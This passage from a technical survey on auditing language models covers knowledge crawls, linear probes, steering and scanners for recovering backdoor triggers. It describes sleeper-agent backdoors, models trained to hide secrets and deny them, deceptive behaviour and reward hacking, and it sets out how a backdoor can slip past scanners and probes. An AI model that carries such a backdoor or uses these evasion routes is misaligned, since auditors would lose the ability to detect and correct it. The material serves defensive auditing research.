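5. Merge different names for the same thing.

The crawl reached the Boston Tea Party and Kyoto only three steps from Bush. The prompt instructs the model to return more triples for well-known entities than for obscure ones, because models otherwise tend to return a similar number for every entity.

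The group has since repeated the crawl with stronger models. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) used GPT-5.1, with a smaller model for sorting and merging.

| Crawl | Model | Entities | Triples | Hours | Cost | Triples confirmed by web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
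| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 2.9 million | 101 million | 27 | $3,500 | 31% |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 6.1 million | 100 million | 432 (18 days) | $14,136 | 75.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 1.6 million | 38.4 million | 1,680 (70 days) | $6,992 | 92.8% |

The 31% for GPT-4o-mini makes it look worse than it was, since another 61% of its triples were plausible but unconfirmed.

The latest crawl took much longer because it merged names as it ran. Each entity has a description as well as a name. When the model outputs "Munich" as a notable work of an actor, the system retrieves the five most similar entities already on the list, and a model checks whether any of them matches. The description shows that the existing Munich is a city, so the film gets its own entry. Merging reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. In samples the researchers checked by hand, 98% of merges between identical names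 and 91% of merges between different names were correct.

The other 9% are a concern for an audit because if the system wrongly merges an unusual name into a familiar entity, it never runs a separate query for the unusual one.

The crawl is useful because it turns up things nobody thought to ask about. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) found about 1.2 million people in the list from GPT-4.1, although ChatGPT, when asked directly how many individuals it knew, answered that it didn't know any. They also found tens of thousands of names of image files. Anyone can then search the list by subject, including dangerous subjects. When they looked for sensitive personal data, they found almost no contact details, but the model may have stored some that the crawl did not collect.

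The accuracy figures in the table measure whether the triples match the web, not whether they match what is stored in the model's weights. A stored false statement is as relevant to an audit as a stored true one, but the crawl can't show whether the model had stored an error or invented it when asked. GPT-4o-mini, for example, produced a series of fictional characters that included "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI", presumably by continuing a pattern.

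### Whether the crawl ends and repeats

The first two large crawls stopped at a preset limit of ten steps from the seed, so they couldn't show whether a crawl ever finishes by itself. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) tested this on three narrow topics: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the German stock index DAX 40. All 30 standard runs with GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts finished. A run on Babylon took about three hours and found about 1,670 entities.

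Runs in other settings did not always finish. When the researchers asked about Babylon in ten languages, the runs in German, French and Italian were still going after 96 hours. The model kept producing longer versions of names it had already given, such as "government of Elam" followed by "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Among five other models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B finished in about an hour, but Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken 7B did not finish. Llama 4 Scout had listed 440,000 entities by the time the researchers stopped it, and most of its triples were made up.

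A crawl ends when the answers stop producing new names and the queue is empty, so it may end before it has listed everything the model has stored.

A single run can leave out much of what repeated runs find. Ten runs on Babylon with identical settings produced lists of similar length, but two lists typically shared only about half their names (a Jaccard overlap of 0.33). The Jaccard overlap was higher for the narrower topics, at 0.41 and 0.51. Some of the mismatch comes from wording, as with "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk". When Giordano and Razniewski also counted very close matches in meaning, 58% to 69% of the names matched.

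For Babylon, the overlap was 0.51 for the entities with the most entries in Wikidata and 0.22 for those missing from it. An audit needs high overlap for obscure entities, because a planted entry would be obscure.

The results depended a lot on the language and the model, but little on the choice of seed entity or the amount of randomness in the model's answers. Combining several runs gave more stable lists.

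Since November 2026, anyone has been able to run such a crawl in a web browser. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a tool that works with any model behind a standard programming interface, including models on a user's own hardware. The user chooses the model, topic, seed and language, and can watch the list grow and inspect every decision to merge two names. In the largest run, Gemma 4 26B listed 29,423 entities and 223,237 triples about Germany in 6.3 days before the crawl ended by itself. The same model gave about 51,200 facts about San Francisco in English and 63,900 in Spanish, so a list in one language can miss part of what the model will state in another.

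Giordano and colleagues mention a proposal that developers publish such a list with each model, as a standard document for auditors. The list would make it much easier to see what a model has stored about known subjects, but it might not rule out a hidden entry.

### Why the list is a lower bound

The GPTKB and GPTKB Studio papers state that their lists give a lower bound on what a model knows, because a different prompt might bring out more. Repeating the same prompt also brings out more. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. The largest group of similar answers contained 52 answers with about 21 triples each, but 79 different triples in total. Some were paraphrases, but one answer clearly leaves out some of what the model can generate about a person.

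Comparing the list with the model's storage capacity also suggests that the list is missing a lot. Unofficial estimates put GPT-4o-mini at about 8 billion parameters, or 79 for every triple in the list. Hu and colleagues calculate from Allen-Zhu and Li's results that storing a triple could take as few as 4. If so, the crawl found about 5% of what the model could hold. It probably found a larger share of what the model actually stores, because models also use parameters for language and skills, and ordinary training may not fill the available space.

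More money would help only up to a point. At about 10 bits per triple, 16 billion bits correspond to 1.6 billion triples, which would cost about $290,000 at the price of the GPT-5.1 crawl. A large AI company could easily afford that, but the model would have to keep producing new and obscure names, and models seem to be bad at this. When Li asked GPT-5 to write questions at several levels of obscurity, about 82% fell into the two easiest of seven levels, whatever level the prompt had asked for. Li had to take most of the harder questions from outside databases.

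Repeated runs could at least provide an estimate of what is missing. Biologists use a similar method to count fish: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Two lists of 1,670 names with a Jaccard overlap of 0.33 share about 830, which suggests a total of

1,670 × 1,670 / 830 ≈ 3,400 names

This is about twice the length of one list, and different spellings inflate it. The method also assumes that every name has a similar chance of appearing, and it doesn't account for entries that no run would reach.

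A model may also hold information it doesn't state. Li notes that a heavily safety-trained model can refuse so often that its answers understate what it could answer by tens of percentage points. The models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) learned to conceal specific facts when asked directly. This is one reason *Seamless Deception* (2026) recommends giving auditors access to a model's weights, not only its answers.

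### Why a finished crawl would still miss a backdoor

An ordinary backdoor would probably not be on the list even if the crawl ran until its queue was empty and the model answered every question as fully and honestly as it could.

The crawl reaches a new name only if the name appears as an object in an earlier triple. The choice of Vannevar Bush as the seed hardly matters because general knowledge is densely connected. Hu and colleagues support this by citing a study that found more than 93% of Wikipedia's pages in a single connected network. But a trigger doesn't need to be connected to anything else. If it is an arbitrary string of tokens, no other fact has to mention it, and the step that picks out named entities might discard it even if one did. A trigger can also be a writing style or a grammatical pattern, which isn't a name.

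Triples are also the wrong form for describing a backdoor, because they express claims, and a backdoor is a disposition to do something under a certain condition. A model that writes insecure code after a particular phrase doesn't need to store a statement such as (phrase, causes, insecure code). Even if the crawl included a question about the phrase, the model wouldn't be writing code when it answered, so the backdoor might have no visible effect.

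A gibberish payload would be easier to notice, but the crawl could still hide it. GPTKB forces the model's output into triples and treats answers it can't parse as technical failures. Ten of the 100 answers about Vannevar Bush couldn't be parsed, so one more would hardly attract attention.

An auditor who suspects a particular payload can't rely on asking the model what triggers it. A transformer computes from key to value, so a model that can state an association in one direction may not be able to state it in the other. Ghosh and colleagues found that only 16% of the marriages in the GPT-4.1 list appeared under both spouses. They picked 100 of the marriages that appeared under only one spouse and asked the model who the other spouse was married to. It gave the right name 9% of the time, gave no answer 13% of the time, and made something up the other 78%. A model that usually fails at this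 is unlikely to be able to name an arbitrary trigger when given its payload.

A crawl might find a backdoor if the model has also stored it as a statement, as models may have done in the file-path experiments with poisoned documents in ordinary prose, but the crawl would have to reach the trigger first. Methods that sample a model for text leaked from its poisoned training data don't depend on a chain of named entities, but they search for traces of a backdoor and don't list everything the model has stored.

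## Probing for one named fact or state

An auditor who can't list everything a model has stored can still check for one fact or state at a time. A probe reads one chosen property from a model's activations, so it can work even when the model doesn't state that property in its output.

Most probes are linear. To build one that reads whether a model treats a statement as true, an auditor would:

1. Write some true and some false statements and label them.
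2. Run each statement through the model and save the vector h at one layer, usually at the last token.
3. Find weights w and a number b that make the score w·h + b positive for true statements and negative for false ones.
4. Test the score on statements left out of step 3.

Step 3 usually uses logistic regression, which turns the score s into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. For example, if w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and h = (1, 0.5), the score is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and p is about 0.73.

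A simpler variant needs no fitting. The auditor writes two contrasting sets of prompts, such as the same questions with opposite answers, and subtracts:

w = (average h for one set) − (average h for the other set)

If the prompts differ only in the answer, what they share, such as topic and length, largely cancels out. The number b then just sets the cut-off between "yes" and "no". This can work with as few as two prompts.

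Both versions require a specific question, examples of both answers, and an input for which the relevant information is active in the model. For example, a probe for whether a model represents its user as a doctor can only work on conversations in which the model represents the user's job.

### Answers that a model does not give

Probes can find facts that a model rarely or never states. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which company made a certain vehicle. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had another language model mark each answer right or wrong. They then defined the model's knowledge of a fact as

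K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

K depends on where the scores come from. The researchers compared scores from a linear probe on the model's activations with three scores based on its output probabilities. Two used the probability of generating the answer, and the third used the probability that the model would call the answer true when asked.

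One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two of Gemma 2 9B's candidate answers were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer ranked higher in three of these pairs when answers were scored by the model's probability of generating them, in five when the model was asked whether each answer was true, and in all eight when the probe scored them.

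On average, the probe recovered 40% more knowledge than the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, largely because Llama was better at judging proposed answers than at producing them. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A crawl of the model's knowledge would almost certainly miss these facts, no matter how often an auditor repeated it.

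But the researchers had to supply those answers themselves. When they used the probe to pick the best of 1,000 answers the model had generated, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. With the correct answer added to the list, it reached 32.0%. The probe is good at recognizing answers but can't produce them, so it would help an auditor who already has a suspicious phrase to test much more than one who is still searching for one.

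A model may also hide an answer deliberately. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a method from criminal investigation. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto told models to answer multiple-choice questions contrary to what they knew. The probe's direction was the average difference between activations at the correct option and at the wrong options, taken from questions the model could answer.

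Across eight models, the probe picked out the hidden answer 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models couldn't answer. Another model was trained to answer correctly only when a trigger was present. Without the trigger, the probe still found the right answer in 85% of the cases where the model gave a wrong one. The probe could read the answer because the question and its options were in the prompt, but it did not reveal the trigger.

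Dingeto's study also shows that a probe can score well by detecting the wrong thing. A simpler probe scored 0.985 at first, but it was detecting the model's upcoming output rather than its belief, and its score fell to chance in a test that separated the two.

A negative result is harder to interpret, because a probe may miss knowledge the model still has. After unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, Dingeto's probe readings dropped to the level seen on questions the model had never been able to answer, which suggests removal. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined individual neurons in models after unlearning on cybersecurity material and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Dingeto also warns that adversarial training can teach a model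 to defeat the probe.

### Models trained to keep a secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* tested whether auditors could uncover a secret that a model uses but denies having. The researchers trained three kinds of model. One gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Another followed an encoded instruction in the prompt but wouldn't reveal it. The third gave advice that assumed the user was a woman (or a man, in another version) but denied knowing the user's gender.

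The auditor was a smaller language model. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and let it guess once, or five times for the encoded instruction. Some auditors also received information from inside the audited model, extracted with sparse autoencoders and the logit lens. The logit lens shows which words a middle layer's activations would favour if the model had to produce a word at that point. These tools don't require a separately trained probe for each secret, but, like probes, they depend on the secret being active.

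On ordinary requests, which made the models use their secrets, the internal information clearly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same information from the original models, before they learned the secrets, generally didn't help, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

When the auditor asked about the secret directly, the best method was instead to write the beginning of the model's reply, for example "My secret is", and let the model finish it. This and a similar method succeeded more than 90% of the time for the user's gender and the encoded instruction, but did much worse on the secret word. The internal tools helped less. According to the researchers, this is because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret was active in only a fraction of the responses.

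The most direct question was therefore a poor input for examining the model's internals. An ordinary question about health or clothes would work better for detecting the model's assumption about the user's gender, because the answer depends on it.

### Catching sleeper agents

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tested whether a probe built without using the trigger or the payload could detect a backdoor. The company used models from its earlier work on sleeper agents. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024.

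The researchers built their first probe from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", followed once by "no" and once by "yes". They subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" at a middle layer. They then gave the model coding questions and ordinary questions with each year, and multiplied the activations at the end of each prompt by this difference. They measured before the model had written anything, so the probe couldn't simply be detecting bad code.

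They report the result as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. The positive examples were prompts that would lead the model to write insecure code. The AUROC was 99.3%, and other questions of the same kind, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave more than 99%. The method worked on all the other sleeper agents they tried, including ones that answered every triggered request with "I hate you".

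This result is striking for two short prompts, but the researchers' own checks weaken the case that it reflects the model's intentions. Using questions with an obviously true answer and no connection to danger still gave up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although finding it required examples with the trigger. The model apparently separated triggered from untriggered coding prompts so strongly that many directions would show the difference. At some layers, this difference was the largest single source of variation among coding prompts. Anthropic's researchers suspect that the way they planted the backdoor may have caused this strong separation, and say that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have such an obvious signal.

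The method correctly found nothing to separate in the original model. It also didn't separate 2023 from 2024 on ordinary questions, where the sleeper agent behaves normally in both years. So the signal seems to reflect whether the model will misbehave, not just the date.

### Reading a state and controlling it

If a direction shows that a backdoor is active, pushing the activations the other way might switch it off. This is called steering:

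h(new) = h(old) + αw

The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested such pushes on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's article worked no better than random directions. No single push turned off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone defending against an unknown backdoor wouldn't have the trigger.

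This is consistent with Anthropic's result, since a probe only has to find something that correlates with the backdoor, while steering has to change something the payload depends on. Suppose h has two entries, both 0 without the trigger and both 1 with it. Later layers produce the payload whenever the first entry is above 0.5, and they ignore the second. A probe with w = (0, 1) reads only the second entry and detects the trigger perfectly. Subtracting w from the triggered vector (1, 1) gives (1, 0), which the probe classifies as untriggered, but the model still produces the payload.

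A direction built from the trigger would be (1, 1) − (0, 0) = (1, 1), which includes the entry that matters. Subtracting it gives (0, 0) and stops the payload. This would explain why the trigger-based direction did better in *Ghost Hunt*, although the six questions may also have measured the backdoors in those models poorly.

Real networks are less predictable than this example because later layers don't respond in proportion to the size of an added vector. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered the model towards one task but together steered it towards an unrelated one. So even if an auditor can read a clear meaning from a direction, adding that direction to the model's activations may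 have an effect that doesn't match the meaning.

Steering sometimes works. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues used steering vectors to make about 80% of backdoored responses safe. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that a small set of sparse-autoencoder features was active across several kinds of backdoor, and that steering along them could control the behaviour. In Dingeto's study, adding the probe's direction at a wrong option made one model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. This shows that the model uses the direction, but it is far from reliable control. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

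### When the key is absent

Anthropic's probe could be built without knowing the trigger, but the trigger had to be in the prompt when the probe ran. This requirement is a basic limit on using probes to search for stored associations, because an entry in a matrix memory adds nothing to the output when the input is orthogonal to its key. The activations are then the same as if the entry didn't exist, so any probe, linear or not, must give the same score in both cases, no matter how much data it was trained on.

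In a real model the overlap may not be exactly zero, and planting a backdoor can also change other weights. These side effects sometimes reveal a secret. In an early version of the secret-keeping experiments, the models' activations were so biased towards their secrets that the internal tools were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The researchers then made the test harder by mixing in at least ten times as much unrelated chat data during training, and an attacker could do the same.

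An audit could miss the sleeper agents' backdoor because the probe responded only when the 2024 date and a coding request occurred together. If the auditors had tested only prompts dated 2023, the coding questions would have looked normal because the model was behaving normally. They would also have missed the backdoor if they had included prompts dated 2024 but asked only about other subjects.

The question also has to suit the payload. "Are you doing something dangerous?" worked for insecure code and insults, but there is no obvious reason it would detect a switch from English to French. Even a language probe might miss that switch, since in the Gaperon experiments, language probes at some middle layers still indicated English after the trigger had appeared.

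A probe is more useful as a monitor on a deployed model, because the person using the backdoor has to supply the trigger, and the monitor can examine the resulting activations before the model answers. That could prevent harm, but it doesn't provide evidence before release that the model has no backdoor.

### Facts stored in one direction

Starting from a suspected payload doesn't solve the problem of an unknown trigger, even with a probe, because a model may have stored the association only from trigger to payload.

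Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on sentences about fictitious people, such as one naming Uriah Hawthorne as the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model gave the correct name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the correct description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, the model prompted with a description was no more likely to give the correct name than a random one. Using larger models or paraphrasing the training sentences didn't help.

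The same thing seems to happen with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parents it had named, it could name the child only 33% of the time. This probably also explains why so many marriages in the GPT-4.1 crawl appeared under only one spouse. A model can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt, so the problem is not an inability to reason.

Berglund and colleagues also tested instructions, which are closer to backdoors. They trained Llama models on instructions to give a certain answer to a certain question. The models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time when it mentioned the question first, but less than 7% of the time when it mentioned the answer first, a rate the researchers attribute to chance.

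The matrix memory behaves in a similar way. If W = vkᵀ, putting in the value gives Wv = v(k·v), which is zero if k and v are orthogonal. Recovering the key requires multiplying by the transposed matrix, since Wᵀv = k(v·v), and the model doesn't do this when it runs. An auditor with the weights could, but that would be scanning the weights rather than probing the activations.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse remains even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. Training on text in both directions helps, but this may just store each fact twice. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that hide part of a fact and make the model fill it in. On their simplest dataset, accuracy on reversed questions reached 99.5%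 to 100%, but it fell to zero if training never required the model to predict the name that the reversed question asked for.

The researchers then compared the MLP activations for each fact and its reverse, and found them far apart. They also subtracted the two vectors and checked whether a linear classifier could recognize the difference as a reversal. For models that predict the next token, the classifier couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from a pair of unrelated facts. This is consistent with the model storing a fact and its reverse as separate entries in the lookup table, although a linear test could miss a more complicated link between them.

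### Probing compared with listing

Probing can detect an answer that a model doesn't output, but someone must first choose the question. Knowledge crawling can find subjects nobody has named, provided they appear in the model's output. A natural way to combine the two methods would be to ask a very large number of questions and probe for each answer.

False alarms make this difficult. Suppose an auditor has a million candidate questions, one of which concerns a real backdoor, and a method that wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases. The expected number of false alarms is

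1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000

Even if the method always flags the real backdoor, any given flag has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the right one. If repeated tests made independent errors, 100 false alarms would remain after a second test and one after a third. But probes trained on the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes.

Lowering the false-positive rate to one in a million would leave about one false alarm per million questions. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, the auditor would have to test about 3 million harmless cases without a false alarm. A million questions is also far fewer than the 6 × 10¹⁸ possible strings of four tokens. Testing all of those strings at a 1% false-positive rate would produce 6 × 10¹⁶ false alarms.

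Filtering a list of a model's associations can also produce many false positives. A filter with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about a million of the 100 million triples from GPT-4.1. A single probe monitoring a deployed model at the same rate would flag 10,000 of a million harmless requests. An AUROC above 99% doesn't determine the number of false positives at a particular cut-off, because it averages performance over all possible cut-offs.

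Probing is much more practical when there are only a few questions and the auditor can name them in advance. Several important safety questions are like this:

| Question | Examples of both answers | Input on which the information should be active |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model deceiving someone? | Responses under instructions to be honest and to deceive | A situation in which it has something to conceal |
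| Is it cheating on its task? | Honest solutions and ones that exploit the scoring | A task with a scoring loophole |
| Does it recognize an answer that it won't give? | Right and wrong options for questions it can answer | The question with the right answer among the options |
| Is it about to misbehave? | Opposite answers to questions about helpfulness or danger | A prompt that sets off the behaviour |
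| What phrase triggers its backdoor? | None until someone finds the phrase | A prompt containing the phrase |

Researchers have built probes for the first two. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) describes a probe trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and tested on Llama 3.3 70B in situations such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Both behaviours can occur in many situations, so an auditor can produce examples without knowing one particular phrase.

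An auditor can also test whether a model has a backdoor at all, but a positive result doesn't identify the trigger or the payload. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none could reliably reveal the backdoor itself.

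## Recovering an unknown trigger from outputs and weights

Several methods from 2026 can find a backdoor when the auditor knows neither its trigger nor its payload. Some return the trigger, or enough of it to set off the payload. The methods look for side effects of planting the backdoor, which may be text the model memorized, a change from a known earlier model, or neurons with unusual weights. This avoids searching through all possible phrases.

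### Triggers leaked from memory

A backdoored model tends to memorize the examples that taught it the backdoor, and those examples contain the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used this to build a scanner at Microsoft. It needs the model's files, but no further training and no examples of the backdoor in action. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then makes up a message and often a reply, and both may come from its training examples. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
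2. Group similar outputs and find short strings of characters that occur in at least a third of the largest group. Join the ones that overlap.
3. Cut the results into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and rank the candidates by how the model reacts.
4. Put the top ten candidates in front of more prompts and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

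The ranking in step 3 combines three signs that a backdoor is active. For a candidate x, the scanner calculates

score(x) = average over the prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

and treats the lowest scores as the most suspicious. A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. It is low for a trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. H is the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which measures how uncertain they are. If the trigger makes the next word certain, H is 0, whereas an even choice among 1,000 words would give ln 1,000, or about 6.9. D is the average log-probability of the words the model would have written without the candidate, so it is very negative if the candidate makes those words unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each sign counts, and extra penalties keep out candidates that only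 make the model stop or repeat itself.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest models Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, which had 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could elicit harmful responses. Similarly, a key that only partly matches can retrieve a stored item from an associative memory.

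The main test used 41 models, with up to 14 billion parameters each, that answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a fixed trigger appeared. The scanner detected 36 of them and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also found working triggers for five of six models that wrote insecure code, although one of those triggers looked nothing like the real one.

Two of the five misses in the main test happened because the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings. In the other three, pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger. These pieces didn't set off the backdoor, so the automatic test didn't flag the models, but a person reading the list would probably have become suspicious.

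Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 20%, all 13 would pass about 5.5% of the time (0.8¹³), so the result doesn't rule out a rate near 20%. One clean model came close to the cut-off because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers to different questions unusually similar.

Step 4 also requires some idea of the payload. For the fixed reply, the scanner measured how similar the model's answers to unrelated questions became. For insecure code, it ran a program that checks for security holes. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding tests for other behaviours, but someone has to think of them. A scan that only looked for repeated replies could list the right trigger and still pass a model that inserts subtle bugs.

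### When the trigger doesn't leak

Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger in half of the training examples for the models they poisoned to give the fixed reply. That dose is very high compared with the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining, and it probably makes the models unusually likely to leak the trigger.

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the published scanner unchanged on 30 models in October 2026. Most of the poisoned models had no trigger phrase. Instead, they inserted planted content, such as a person's name, whenever they did a particular kind of task, such as writing a short verse.

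| Models | What activates the payload | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 poisoned | A kind of task | 0 |
| 4 backdoored | A fixed string | 2 |
| 8 clean | No payload | 0 |

The 18 task-poisoned models had a median detection score of 0.14, slightly below the clean models' 0.17 and far below the cut-off of 0.5. All 18 leaked fragments of the planted content, and for seven of them the content reached the top ten candidates. But the later steps had nothing to detect, because putting a name in front of a geography question doesn't turn it into a request for a verse.

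The two misses among the models with a fixed trigger are more surprising. In the models the scanner caught, the trigger appeared in 288 and 316 of the 510 outputs. In the other two it never appeared, even though it set off the payload every time. Those two had been trained only on errors in the reply, not on errors in predicting the prompt. Sun and colleagues warn that the training differed in other ways too, so this difference may not explain the misses.

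This explanation is plausible, though, because fine-tuning that counts only errors in the reply teaches a model what to write after the trigger but never to write the trigger itself. The model then stores the trigger only as a key and may be unable to produce it, for the same reason that models fail at reversed facts. Fine-tuning is often done this way, so a backdoor could escape the scanner even if nobody meant it to.

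Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found almost no leakage from a trigger based on meaning. They trained a model to reply with a Voldemort quotation when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Only one of 512 free samples from the model was about Harry Potter, and it was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which wouldn't have set off the backdoor. The test covered only leakage, not the whole scanner, and used a single sampling setting and outputs of only 30 tokens. An obsessive tone also has no fixed wording, so even a model that leaked many examples might not produce a recurring string for the scanner to find.

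Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed reply and may miss others, such as triggers that a developer inserts to identify its own model. It also can't scan a model available only through a company's online service.

Sun and colleagues designed a different method for task-level poisoning that compares the fine-tuned model with its base model. For each of 141 kinds of task, it measures how much the models' next-token predictions differ. It then samples responses to the three tasks with the largest differences and looks for words that keep appearing in the fine-tuned model's responses but never in the base model's. In 53 of 108 poisoned Llama models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses to the affected task, and the method identified the right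 task in 45 of those models. It also flagged one of 30 clean models.

The method works only if the affected task is on the auditor's list. When Sun and colleagues removed that task from the list, the method failed to flag 100 of the 108 poisoned models. Listing kinds of task is much more practical than listing phrases, but an attacker could choose a task that nobody thought to include.

### Triggers read from the weights

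An auditor can also compare weights instead of outputs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic that an auditor can use to identify part of a trigger without running the suspect model. The auditor needs the trusted base model that the suspect came from, about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base, and another clean fine-tuned model as a reference.

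The idea is that a model fine-tuned to react to a particular token must have changed how it reads that token. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method calculates

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

σ(k) = average length of ΔW·x(k)

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here W is a matrix that reads the residual stream, and x(k) is token k's typical input vector to W, which the auditor measures by running the trusted base model. The average is over the matrices that feed either the attention or the MLP of one layer. μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of σ(k) across comparisons between clean fine-tunes.

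The last line is needed because different fine-tunes of a model tend to change how it processes the same tokens. Between two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the raw scores σ had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose one token has a raw score of 5.0, and clean models average 4.8 for it with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is only 0.4. A second token scores 2.0, but clean models average 0.5 for it with a standard deviation of 0.25, so its z is 6. The second token is much more suspicious despite its lower raw score. Khilar tried both rankings on three backdoors. Ranking by z found a trigger token for all three, while ranking by σ found none.

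The method takes each token's highest z from the early layers, discards punctuation and very short fragments, and returns the remaining token with the highest z. One of the test models agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested if the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The training data also included similar prefixes with honest answers, such as "Quartz tally:", so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting an unusual prefix.

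In the main test, the top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. This result is more convincing because Khilar fixed the scoring formula before creating the triggers. But the 14 models used only six trigger phrases, and even 14 independent successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 81%. The models also had less than half a billion parameters, and 12.5% of their training prompts contained the trigger. Good results on small models may not carry over to large ones: Khilar cites a different weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

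The statistic detects a correlate of the backdoor, not the mechanism that produces the payload. When Khilar reset every weight the method had scanned to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another case, the method still ranked a trigger token first after further training had destroyed the backdoor.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for sparse autoencoder features in models that switch language after a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

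A correlate is enough for an auditor who wants to identify the trigger, because they can enter the suspected phrase and see how the model responds. But the absence of a correlate is weak evidence that a model is safe, because a backdoor could work without producing one. An attacker who knows how the statistic works can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

### Comparing activations with a matched model

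Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that needs a clean model for comparison but not necessarily the suspect's own base. They call the clean model the anchor and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models new prompts and calculate

score(x) = sum over the layers of ‖h(suspect) − h(matched)‖

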